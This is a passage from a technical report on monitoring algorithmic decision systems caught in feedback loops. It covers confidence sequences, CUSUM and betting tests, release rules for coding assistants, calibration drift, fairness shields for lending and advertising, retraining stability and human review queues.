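For the first two criteria, the monitor gives more weight to the records of patients who received a treatment that clinicians rarely choose for similar people, much as Weber and colleagues do in ELF. This is harder when the model is very accurate, because clinicians follow it so closely that almost nobody receives the other treatment. The third criterion requires neither these weights nor, with ordinary records, a preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatments.

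Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden loss of accuracy in 12 settings and looked for it with a sequential test that limits false alarms over a long run. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the loss when it affected all patients, partly because precision had already dropped as soon as clinicians began acting on the predictions. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that allowed for treatment, those using the third criterion consistently detected the most changes.

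Randomising follow-up appointments sped up detection when the model became less accurate for patients who received one, because more patients did so than in ordinary practice, but it slowed detection when the model became less accurate for the remaining patients, because there were fewer of them to learn from. The third criterion worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised ones, and Feng and colleagues suggest that using it with ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model.

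Ansari and colleagues object that monitors of this kind can signal a change in performance without estimating its size, which a hospital needs to know before deciding how to respond. They also note that an earlier method of the same type, from *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), became less effective in simulation as clinicians trusted the model more.

The weakest point of any monitor that relies on ordinary practice is its assumption that the records are complete. If a nurse books a follow-up because a patient seems confused about their medication, and nobody records the confusion, patients with and without appointments differ in ways the monitor cannot adjust for. A hospital could test the assumption by randomising appointments for a few patients about whom clinicians are undecided, then checking whether the randomised and ordinary records give similar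 results. It would still have to rely on the assumption for patients whose treatment clinicians consider obvious.

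## Testing repeatedly without false alarms

Even with sound records, an evaluator who tests a system often enough will eventually report a breach that didn't happen. If a regulator runs an independent test on a fair lender every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% after a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 95% after five years.

Real tests are rarely independent, because each one reuses some of the previous test's data, but repeating them still produces too many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) examined a common way of checking an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. Engineers compare the judge's grades with human grades over a rolling window and repeat a test at the 5% significance level whenever a new grade arrives. On data in which nothing changed, this method raised an alarm in 75% of runs.

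The simplest way to limit false alarms is to divide the allowed error rate among the tests. Twelve tests at 0.42% each have at most about a 5% chance of any false alarm, whether or not they are independent. But the evaluator has to know in advance how many tests there will be, and each test becomes less sensitive. The method doesn't suit a system that someone checks after every decision for as long as it runs.

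### At one moment or at every moment

Cano and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for a monitor, a procedure that tracks a running system and reports an interval for some metric. Under a pointwise guarantee, the interval at any one time step contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Under a uniform guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval in the run contains the true value. Statisticians call a series of intervals with the uniform guarantee a confidence sequence. A monitor with only the pointwise guarantee is almost certain to report an interval that misses the true value at some step of an endless run.

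If a lender's chance of approving an applicant never changes, the interval after *t* decisions is the share approved so far, plus or minus ε:

pointwise ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2*t*) )

uniform ε = √( 1.1 × [2 ln(π ln *t* / √6) + ln(2/δ)] / *t* )

With 1,000 decisions and δ at 5%, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. The pointwise error is √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043. The square bracket in the uniform formula is 4.36 + 3.69 = 8.05, so the uniform error is √(1.1 × 8.05/1,000), or 0.094.

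| Decisions | Pointwise error | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | ±0.282 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.094 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | ±0.031 |
| 100,000 | ±0.004 | ±0.010 |

The uniform interval is a little over twice as wide as the pointwise one and takes five times as many decisions, about 5,050, to narrow to ±0.043.

A gap between two groups is harder to pin down, because the errors for the two groups add up. For a lender with 2,000 applicants per group each quarter, the uniform interval for the gap is ±14 points after one quarter and still ±5 points after two years. The pointwise figures are ±6.6 and ±2.3. (Both formulas are cautious, since they hold for any number of decisions. The standard error of 1.6 points used earlier would give about ±3.1 after one quarter.)

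An evaluator who will publish one number on a date fixed in advance can use the pointwise interval. Anyone who plans to act on the first alarm, or who might end a trial early because the results look good, needs the uniform interval.

### What a monitor has to assume

A feedback loop can change the approval rate, so a monitor that treats the rate as fixed may produce a wrong result with high confidence. Cano and colleagues survey monitors for four settings.

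| Setting | What the monitor needs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | The outcomes | The rate, now and at any horizon |
| Observed Markov chain | The outcomes and the state behind each one | The rate now or a set number of steps ahead |
| Hidden Markov chain | The outcomes, a start in the long-run state and a bound on the mixing time | The long-run average |
| Rate that shifts by a known amount | The outcomes and the size of each shift | The rate now and the average rate so far |

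*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two Markov settings with a bank whose applicants belong to group A or B and have a credit score from 1 to 4. If the monitor records the scores, it can treat all decisions about group A applicants with a score of 3 as tosses of one coin, because each such applicant has the same chance of approval. It can then estimate every rate with a few counters.

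This no longer works if the monitor records only each applicant's group and the bank's decision, because a run of refusals might reflect either a stricter bank or a run of low scores. Henzinger and colleagues therefore assume that the chain is already in its long-run state and that the evaluator knows an upper limit on its mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the chain's starting point has little effect on where it is.

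In the hidden setting, the pointwise error for a simple approval rate is 3√τ times the fixed-rate error, where τ is the limit on the mixing time, so the same precision requires 9τ times as many decisions. In the earlier example of two coins, one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the process switches coins once in 1,000 tosses on average, its mixing time is about 350 tosses, and the monitor needs about 3 million tosses to reach the ±0.043 that a single fixed coin gives after 1,000. The wide interval keeps the monitor from reporting a long-run average of 90% after a long spell with the first coin.

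Henzinger and colleagues argue that a system will be in its long-run state once it has run for a long time. The assumption that it is in that state is therefore weakest just after launch, when a new policy has only begun to change its population. Both kinds of chain also have fixed transition probabilities, so retraining the model can invalidate the monitor.

### A rate that moves after every outcome

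The fourth setting comes closest to a feedback loop. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) starts with a coin whose chance of heads rises by a known amount after each head and falls by the same amount after each tail. A plain average mixes tosses that had different chances of heads. The paper's method subtracts the known changes from each outcome, averages the results to estimate the starting chance, then adds the changes back.

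Suppose each shift is 0.05 and the first four tosses are heads, heads, heads, tails, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Before each toss, the chance of heads had moved by a total of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Subtracting these shifts from the outcomes gives 1, 0.95, 0.90 and −0.15, and their average, 0.675, estimates the starting chance. Adding 0.15 gives an estimate of 0.825 for the chance at the fourth toss, compared with a plain average of 0.75. Four tosses are far too few for a useful estimate, but the same arithmetic works for any number.

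In the lending version, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 1 point and a default lowers it by 1, except at the ends of the scale. If the borrower's group has *N* members, its mean score moves by 1/*N*. The monitor estimates each group's current mean from the applicants it observes and subtracts one mean from the other. This does not require knowing the bank's policy or anyone's chance of repayment.

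Henzinger and colleagues ran this monitor on lending simulations from ML-fairness-gym, with three starting gaps and two banks, one maximising profit and one also enforcing equal opportunity. Its estimates matched the true gap throughout, and each update took about 3 microseconds. The profit-maximising bank eventually had the smaller gap, as in Srinivasan's account of the same simulator, but here the monitor could detect this during the simulation.

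In a second experiment, an agency divided its staff among 5 or 10 places where incidents occur. Incidents became less frequent in places that received attention and more frequent in the others. The monitor tracked how much the chance that staff would discover an incident differed between two places, and each update took 28 microseconds.

The guarantee in both experiments is pointwise, meaning it holds at any single time chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover someone who watches continuously and acts on the first alarm. It also requires knowing the size of every shift. These sizes are known exactly in a simulation, but a real lender would have to estimate them. Suppose the lender assumes that its loans have raised a group's mean score by 10 points at a steady pace, when the true rise is 8. The method will overstate the current mean by about 1 point, half of the accumulated error. More data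 won't correct this, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

### Why no monitor can judge the infinite future

More data cannot remove the need for an assumption about how a system changes. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that has only ever landed tails. After a million tails, it may keep landing tails forever or switch to heads for good, so its long-run share of heads could be 0 or 1. An interval that is correct in both cases must run from 0 to 1, which makes it useless, and another million tails would not narrow it.

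A lender that can replace its model the day after an audit is like this coin. A claim that its gap will stay below 5 points therefore assumes something about how the lender will behave, such as that it will keep a commitment not to change the model without a new test. An evaluator should state that assumption next to the result.

### Adding up small excesses

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a metric has moved from its usual level. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the output of a change-detection procedure as an alarm time, the first step at which the procedure signals a change.

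The CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") is a classic method that anyone can work by hand. The evaluator picks a reference value halfway between the usual level and the level worth detecting. Each new reading adds its excess over the reference value to a running sum, or subtracts its shortfall, and the sum never goes below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ − reference value)

Suppose a lender's usual gap is 2 points and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 4, so the reference value is 3. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 4.

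| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Gap minus 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The alarm sounds in month 8, although no reading has exceeded the threshold of 5 points and the running average is 3.1. A single gap of 6 among readings of 2 would not have set it off, because it would lift the sum to 3 and the next three months would bring it back to zero. Because the sum cannot go negative, a long good record doesn't delay the alarm as it does with a running average.

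With an alarm level of 2, the alarm would have sounded in month 6, but there would also be more false alarms. The next table shows this tradeoff for independent readings that follow a bell curve. Their average rises by one standard deviation, and the reference value is halfway between the old and new averages.

| Alarm level (standard deviations) | Average readings before a false alarm | Average readings to detect the rise |
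|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 40 | 4.4 |
| 3 | About 120 | 6.4 |
| 4 | About 340 | 8.4 |
| 5 | About 930 | 10.4 |

Each step up the table's first column nearly triples the time between false alarms and adds only two readings of delay. For a platform that takes a reading every hour, the delay at level 5 is short. The lender with 2,000 applicants per group takes one reading a quarter, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. At level 5, it would take more than two and a half years on average to detect a rise from 2.0 to 3.6 points. At level 2, it would take about 13 months and have a false alarm roughly once a decade, so level 2 is probably the better choice for the lender.

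CUSUM limits how often false alarms happen on average, but a false alarm is certain given enough time. It also requires knowing the metric's usual level, or baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* cites work suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for groups of AI agents that learn or drift after launch.

### Betting against the system

A different kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter when the evaluator stops. Suppose an operator promises that at most 10% of an AI assistant's answers will fail an automatic check. An evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is higher. Each failure multiplies the stake by 2.8, and each pass multiplies it by 0.8.

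If exactly 10% of answers fail, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the evaluator can't expect to make money. If fewer fail, the evaluator loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a game with no expected profit has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every answer and sound the alarm when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most α, the evaluator sets the alarm at 1/α times the starting stake. Statisticians call the changing stake an e-process.

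For example, if the first eight answers are pass, pass, fail, pass, fail, fail, pass and fail, the stake after each answer is 0.8, 0.64, 1.8, 1.4, 4.0, 11.2, 9.0 and 25.2, and the alarm sounds at the eighth answer.

The size of the bet determines which problems the test finds quickly. With these bets, the stake reaches 20 after about 20 answers if 30% of answers fail. If only 15% fail, the stake tends to shrink and the test will usually miss the problem. A more cautious bet, with multipliers of 1.45 and 0.95, takes about 40 answers to detect a failure rate of 30%, but it can detect a rate of 15% after about 250. The evaluator may change the bet as results come in, provided each bet is fixed before the next answer arrives.

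A good early record can delay the alarm. If 5% of the first 100 answers fail, the larger bets reduce the stake to about a ten-millionth of its starting value. When the failure rate then jumps to 30%, the stake takes about 125 answers to reach 20, compared with 20 answers if it had not already shrunk. One remedy is to divide the stake among bets that start at different times, so that some of it is still intact when the failure rate rises.

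*What Changed?* (2026) points out that each restart of the test after an alarm brings another chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator has to split one error allowance among all the tests. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, divide this allowance in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. An allowance of 5% would give the first test 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, with alarm levels of 33, 132 and 296.

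These tests are not always slower than the alternatives. In *What Changed?*, a betting test took 20% longer to detect a change but raised no false alarms. In Li's experiments, Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit but needed extra data for calibration and detected a slight real change in an AI judge only 8% of the time. Li's betting test detected a silent change in the judge's version in all 60 runs.

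Some evaluators accept a weaker guarantee to get faster alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a test that scores a language model's work after every step and raises an alarm when the scores look more like those of failed attempts than successful ones. Its strict version sets the alarm level at 1/α. Another version uses a sample of past attempts to set a lower level and catches more failures, but its false-alarm rate can exceed α if that sample is unrepresentative.

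### Deciding when an AI system's work is ready

A coding assistant that writes a program, tests it and revises it has the same problem as the monthly audit, because each round gives a bad program another chance to pass by luck. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that if each round has at least a 5% chance of a misleading pass, the chance of releasing a bad program within 12 rounds is at least 45%.

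The method compares each program's test score with those of 170 high-scoring incorrect programs. A perfect score was weak evidence that a program was correct, because 24 of the incorrect programs also had one. Alone, it counts as a result that an incorrect program would get about 15% of the time. The method therefore bets on each score in turn and releases the program once the stake reaches 1/α.

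Cho and Sun tested the method on programming tasks. A model made ten attempts at each task, and the method had access to 30 tests per task. Another 70 hidden tests showed whether each program was correct. The model never produced a correct program in 30 tasks and produced at least one in 148.

| Rule | Bad releases on the 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on the 148 solved tasks | Average attempt at release (solved tasks) |
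|---|---|---|---|
| Release when the model seems confident | 77% | 78% | 2.0 |
| Release when the score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 2.5 |
| Release on one result at the 10% level | 0% | 0% | None |
| Accumulate evidence at the 10% level | 0% | 77% | 6.3 |

The accumulating rule made fewer mistakes than the first two but took more than twice as many attempts. Zero bad releases on only 30 unsolved tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule performs better than its guarantee.

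Khosravi and Huo study a model that keeps learning while in use. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check. The contract applies continuously, so the hospital needs a guarantee that holds at all times. A guarantee at a single time is too weak, and so is one about the long-run average, because a cluster of failures in the first thousand answers would break the contract. Khosravi and Huo's method runs a betting test for each of several confidence levels and releases answers at the least strict level that has passed.

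In 480 test runs on medical, legal, financial and other questions, the method never exceeded its error limit. Five simpler methods, including one that released every answer, exceeded it in most settings. The formal guarantee is slightly weaker because it allows the error to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers.

### When the calibration drifts

Most of these tests depend on calibration data from an earlier period, which show what good or bad performance looks like. If the system or its users change, which a feedback loop can cause by itself, the calibration goes out of date and the stated error rate no longer holds.

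Cho and Sun calculate how quickly the guarantee weakens. If the distribution of calibrated results differs from the assumed one by at most ε at each step, and a single result can multiply the stake by at most *M*, the chance of a bad release within *T* steps is at most

α × (1 + *M*ε)ᵀ

With α at 5%, ε at 1% and *M* at 5, the limit is 8% after 10 steps and 57% after 50. After 62 steps it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A coding assistant that stops after ten attempts can tolerate a little drift, but a monitor that runs for years needs fresh calibration data.

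Each update to the hospital's assistant changes both its answers and the meaning of its confidence scores, so Khosravi and Huo warn that a test calibrated on last week's scores may not apply to this week's. Their guarantee includes an extra term for drift. When they arranged the questions in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders, the method never exceeded its limit. In 9 of those orders, however, it released no answers, which keeps the error rate at zero but leaves the hospital without a working assistant.

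Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, find a similar drawback for AI agents that look up documents and use software tools. Their guarantee is exact if future runs resemble the calibration runs. Under drift, the guaranteed limit on risk rises by the distance between the old and new runs, multiplied by a factor for how strongly risk depends on that distance. With a target of 8%, a distance of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5, the limit rises to 13%. The distance and the factor are both estimates, so they call the result approximate and advise more human review when the drift is large.

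In one experiment that made the right document harder to find, a method that checked only final answers accepted failed runs at a rate of 32%, four times the target. Checking every step reduced that rate to almost zero, but the system had to stop or hand over 69% of runs, compared with 45% when it checked only final answers.

An AI judge can drift too, so a fall in its grades may mean either that the product has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li separates the two by having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Changes in the product cannot affect those answers, so a shift in their grades must come from the judge. In one test, the judge received stricter instructions that made the product appear worse, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

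Li also shows that averaging can hide a local fault. When quality fell on only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics missed the drop at every sampling rate tried, but separate monitors for each topic detected it. Separate monitors need a higher alarm level because each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With ten monitors sharing a 5% false-alarm allowance, the level rises from 20 to 200, and detection takes about 77% longer if the stake grows at a steady rate.

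A test that rarely raises false alarms can still miss real changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) studies companies that release some product changes after automatic evaluation alone and try others on a random share of users first. It proposes an alarm that goes off if the evaluations stop predicting real results, at which point the company returns to user trials. In simulation, the alarm sounded falsely in 2.5% of runs, within the 5% allowance. But when the evaluations stopped predicting results in one particular way, a monitor that relied on the remaining user trials raised the alarm in only 1.7% of runs. The company can instead measure real results for a random sample of the changes it releases without a trial, which gives the monitor data on the cases where the company relies most on the evaluations.

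## What to do when a threshold is crossed

An operator whose system crosses a threshold can override individual decisions, move the cut-off, retrain the model, send cases to people or withdraw the system. Each response also changes the feedback loop.

| Response | Effect on the loop | How soon it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Override decisions | People's records now follow the corrected decisions, but the model stays as it was | At the next decision |
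| Move the cut-off | The population heads for a different long-run state | At the next decision, though the population may take years to adjust |
| Retrain the model | The new model learns from data that the old one shaped, so the loop may settle, cycle or run away | After weeks or months |
| Send cases to people | Reviewers' judgments, including their mistakes, enter the records | As soon as a reviewer is free |
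| Withdraw the system | The system stops shaping new inputs, but its past effects remain and its replacement starts another loop | At once |

A response can close the gap and still do harm. A program that reversed loan refusals until approval rates were equal could lower a group's credit scores, as equal approval rates did in the invented lending example. The operator should therefore simulate each response before relying on it.

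### Shields that meet a target at the end of each period

A shield is a program that sits between the model and the final decision. The shields in *Fairness Shields* receive each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for reversing it. They don't need access to the model. Cano and colleagues compute a shield that always meets the target at the deadline and has the lowest expected total penalty.

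The computation works backwards from the deadline. Suppose three applicants remain this quarter, all from group B, and the lender must approve at least one of them to stay within its threshold. The model has a 50% chance of approving each one. Reversing a refusal carries a penalty of 1 if the case is borderline and 5 if it is clear, and the two kinds of case are equally likely.

1. If the lender reaches the last applicant without an approval, the shield must reverse any refusal, at an average cost of 3. The model refuses half the time, so the expected cost is 1.5.
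2. If the model refuses the second applicant, waiting costs 1.5 on average. The shield therefore reverses a borderline refusal, which costs 1, and lets a clear one stand. Before the model's recommendation is known, the expected cost at this step is 0.625.
3. If the model refuses the first applicant, waiting costs only 0.625, so the shield lets even a borderline refusal stand.

The shield needs only a few running counts, such as how many people from each group have applied and how many the lender has approved. Computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second.

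Cano and colleagues tested shields on four standard data sets, including COMPAS. Without a shield, the models missed the demographic parity target in 44% of cases and the equal opportunity target in 65%. With a shield, they always met the target. At a threshold of 10 percentage points, the shields reduced accuracy by at most 9 points for demographic parity, but by 2 to 60 points for equal opportunity. The equal opportunity shield also requires information after each decision about whether the person would have had the good outcome, which a lender never learns about the people it refuses.

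For a target that recurs every period, the simplest method is to reuse the same shield. This can fail because periods that each have no gap can have a large gap when combined, as at Xu and colleagues' bank. A second method keeps both groups' approval rates within one narrow band, such as 40% to 50%, in every period, which also keeps their overall rates within the band. But a 10-point band requires at least ten people from each group per period, and the shield does nothing when fewer appear. A third method computes a new shield each period from the full record.

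| Method | Demographic parity target met | Equal opportunity target met |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse one shield | 95.7% | 100% |
| Keep both rates in a band | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Recompute each period | 100% | 100% |

All three methods assume that the decisions don't change the mix of applicants and recommendations. If they do, a shield can still meet its target at a deadline, but perhaps not at the lowest cost. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues sketch an extension to systems that change in a known way and say they know of no studies of enforcement in such systems.

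### Shields that push harder as the average drifts

A periodic shield may do nothing for weeks and then override many decisions in a row. The energy shields of Cano and colleagues intervene more gradually. If a decision would push the running average further from a chosen value, the pivot, they override it with a probability that grows with the average's distance from the pivot.

Suppose the website in the earlier advertising example would naturally give company A 60% of its slots. The target range is still 0.4 to 0.6, ideally 0.5. The pivot is 0.5, and the override probability at a running average of μ is 4(μ − 0.5)². When A's share is above 0.5, the shield gives some of A's slots to company B, so the chance that A gets the next slot is

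0.6 × (1 − 4(μ − 0.5)²)

| A's share so far | Chance of overriding a slot for A | Chance that A gets the next slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.550 | 1.0% | 0.594 |
| 0.583 | 2.8% | 0.583 |
| 0.600 | 4.0% | 0.576 |
| 0.700 | 16.0% | 0.504 |

If A's share is below 0.583, A's chance of getting the next slot is higher than its share, so the share tends to rise, and above 0.583 it tends to fall. Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges to the point where it equals that chance. Here the shield overrides 2.8% of A's slots, or 1.7% of all slots.

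The share settles inside the range but never reaches 0.5, because the override probability is zero at the pivot. To hold the share at 0.5, the shield would have to override one in six of A's slots, or 10% of all slots. A designer can do this by moving the pivot below 0.5, for example to 0.4, and choosing a curve whose override probability is one sixth at 0.5.

The general bound on early violations is very loose. In this example, it guarantees less than a 5% chance of being outside the range only after about 345,000 slots, although a normal approximation suggests about 1,300 are enough. Cano and colleagues therefore calculate the early probabilities exactly and use the bound only for the distant future.

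A comparison of energy shields with the earlier kind covered 18 combinations of data set, protected characteristic and model. The earlier shields had a threshold of 15 points for the demographic parity gap. The energy shields had the same threshold in the short run and a long-run target of 7.5 points.

| Shield | Average final gap (points) | Final gap above 7.5 points | Average number of overrides |
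|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 | 1 of 18 | 24.7 |
| Reused periodic | 3.6 | 0 of 18 | 23.5 |
| Recomputed periodic | 7.2 | 5 of 18 | 5.9 |

An operator that only needs to stay below 15 points would do better with the recomputed shield, which made a quarter as many overrides as the energy shield. The energy shield's advantage is its long-run guarantee, but 500 decisions per combination are too few to test it.

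That guarantee weakens when the decision-maker changes. If the natural rate is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it from the model's original decisions and still reach the target. If the rate changes unpredictably, for example because the operator keeps retraining the model, Cano and colleagues can guarantee only that the long-run average stays within some range. The next table applies their formulas to the curve above and to a steeper one from their experiments.

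| Override probability | Share settles at (natural rate 0.6) | Slots overridden | Long-run range if the natural rate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(μ − 0.5)² | 0.583 | 1.7% | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1 − exp(−128(μ − 0.5)²) | 0.531 | 6.9% | 0.43 to 0.57 |

With the gentler curve, the guaranteed range is wider than the target range of 0.4 to 0.6. A system with a feedback loop will probably need the steeper curve and its extra overrides.

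A shield can also hide a worsening model from anyone who looks only at final decisions. If the natural rate rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the share under the first curve rises only from 0.583 to 0.643, but overrides more than triple, from 1.7% to 5.7% of slots. The operator should therefore log the model's original decisions and set a separate threshold for the override rate.

### Whether retraining settles

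Retraining is the usual response to drift of any kind, as the review *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model.

Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a road. If it forecasts no delay, the actual delay is 20 minutes. Each minute of forecast delay reduces the actual delay by some amount, because some drivers take another route. The app retrains weekly, using last week's actual delay as this week's forecast.

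| Cut in delay per forecast minute | Week 1 forecast | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes | 5 | 17.5 | 11.3 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 13.6 | 13.2 |
| 1 minute | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 1.5 minutes | 5 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The first forecast settles near 13.3 minutes, the second cycles, and the third swings more and more widely until it hits its limits. An operator who retrained the third model each time it missed its accuracy threshold would make the problem worse.

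Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the model's loss (its measure of error), which determines how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. For the app, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1, as the table suggests. The proof requires γ to be above zero, so a loss that is merely convex (never curving downwards) isn't enough, and most neural networks don't meet the condition.

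Retraining on older data as well as the latest data can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this converges for a broader class of problems and reports faster convergence in experiments. If the app forecasts the average delay of the last two weeks, even the third forecast settles, at 8 minutes. Averaging dampens overcorrection, but it does not stop a reinforcing loop in which a change in the model causes a larger change in the data in the same direction.

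A stable model can also be harmful, like the hypothetical ECMO model, whose predictions every retraining confirms.

The basic theory assumes that people finish adapting before the next retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, but loan applicants may take years. According to the survey, no known real data set records how a population responds to many different models, so a lender cannot look up its ε.

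An operator can get a rough estimate from its retraining history by dividing each change in the model by the previous one. In the first row of the table, the forecast changes by 12.5, then −6.3, then 3.1, a ratio of about −0.5 each time. If the ratio is above 1 or below −1, the operator should stop retraining. Sampling noise makes the estimate unreliable when the changes are small.

### Learning a cut-off inside the loop

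Moving the cut-off is simpler than retraining because the operator changes only one number. *Optimistic Feasible Search for Closed-Loop Fair Threshold Decision-Making* (Du, 2025) describes a way to find a good cut-off while the system is running. The "threshold" in the title is a cut-off.

The method starts with a list of candidate cut-offs and uses one of them for each batch of 256 people. For each candidate, it records the average reward and the average amount by which the result exceeds each limit, with a margin of error that shrinks as the candidate gets more trials. A candidate is acceptable only if it stays within every limit even after adding the margin. Among acceptable candidates, the method chooses the one with the highest plausible reward. If none is acceptable, it chooses the one with the smallest possible violation. It occasionally tries a random candidate.

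For example, a cut-off with an average gap of 4 points and a margin of 2 fails a threshold of 5. With about four times as many trials, the margin falls to about 1 and the same cut-off passes.

Du tested the method on three simulated feedback loops, two of them built from real credit and COMPAS records. In the credit simulation, the gap ended at 1.3 points, below the threshold of 2. The total violation over the run was 31, compared with 179 for a standard method that penalises violations and 622 for one that ignores them. In all three simulations, the reward was within 0.003 of the reward from the best fixed cut-off that met the limits.

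The test was easier than it sounds, because the best cut-offs accepted 98% to 99.6% of people, and a system that accepts nearly everyone has almost no gap. Du also tried a stricter test, which capped the acceptance rate at 85% and the gap at 1 point. The method's reward and gap did not change, which suggests that it still accepted nearly everyone. In the credit simulation, its total violation under the stricter test was 446, higher than the penalty method's 383.

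Du's simulations built from real records assume that accepting more people from a group brings in more high-scoring people later. But if defaults lower borrowers' scores, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, a search that rewards approval could do harm. With real loans, each trial would also take years to produce a result.

### When reviewers run out of time

Sending uncertain cases to people works only if there are enough reviewers. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that gives each case a risk score and either decides it automatically or adds it to a queue for review. The best policy is to refer a case when

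expected cost of an automatic error ≥ cost of a review + cost of the delay it adds for others

In the simulation, a review costs 2. The expected cost of an automatic error is 50*s*² for a risk score of *s*, and this cost doubles when the model becomes less reliable. The table shows the score above which a case should go to a reviewer.

| | Delay cost of 0 | Delay cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model reliable | 0.20 | 0.49 |
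| Model less reliable | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The operator should therefore refer fewer cases as the queue grows. When the model becomes less reliable, the operator should refer more cases, but only if the added risk of automatic errors outweighs the added future congestion.

No policy can make up for too few reviewers. Suppose ten cases arrive each minute, and safety requires reviewing 40% of them when the model is reliable and 90% when it isn't. If the model is unreliable a fifth of the time, reviewers must handle an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5 cases a minute. Five reviewers who each handle 1.2 cases a minute can keep up, since their total capacity is 6. If the model is unreliable half the time, the average load rises to 6.5, and either the queue grows without limit or fewer cases are reviewed than safety requires.

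| Policy in the simulation | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed referral score | 58.4 | 0.2 | 40.9% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 27.0 | 5.8 | 4.7% |
| Adjusts to the queue and to drift | 26.1 | 6.1 | 2.5% |

Adjusting to the queue produced most of the saving. Adjusting to drift as well reduced the cost by only another 4% but nearly halved the rate of severe errors. The simulation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that drift comes from outside the loop. If the operator retrains the model on reviewers' decisions, any bias in those decisions enters the loop.

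### The applicant whose decision gets reversed

Reversing individual decisions to correct a group average can be unfair to those individuals. Two people with the same score who apply on the same day may get different decisions because of their groups and earlier decisions. With an energy shield, the decision may also depend on a random draw.

A shield that takes an applicant's group into account may also be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on those grounds. An operator in either field would need legal advice before using such a shield.

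A shield can concentrate on borderline cases, where the model's preference is weak. *Fairness Shields* allows for this by giving reversals of borderline decisions a smaller penalty, but its experiments penalized every reversal equally. The energy shield bases its override probability only on the running average, so it reverses clear and borderline decisions equally often.

Another reply is to reverse only refusals, so that nobody loses an approval. Suppose 2,000 people apply from each group and the model approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. To reduce the gap to 5 percentage points, the lender can approve 100 more people from B, or approve 50 more from B and refuse 50 more from A. The first option takes no approvals away from A, but it gives more loans to people who the model predicted would default, and some of those loans will harm the borrowers.

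Cano and colleagues also suggest using a shield to filter the advice a human expert receives. The expert can then consider the person's circumstances, but may not know that the shield changed the recommendation unless the operator shows both versions.

The case for overrides is also stronger if the model's scores are wrong. If the scores understate one group's ability to repay, as Vamossy found for some borrowers, reversing a refusal may correct an error about the applicant. A better model would correct such errors more precisely, so overrides make most sense as a temporary measure while the operator builds one.

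These replies work best for advertising, where a company cares about its share of the slots and has no special claim to any one. They are much weaker for jobs and loans, because a person who loses one gains nothing from a better group average. There, moving a common cut-off or fixing the model is usually easier to justify than overriding individual results.

### A response plan

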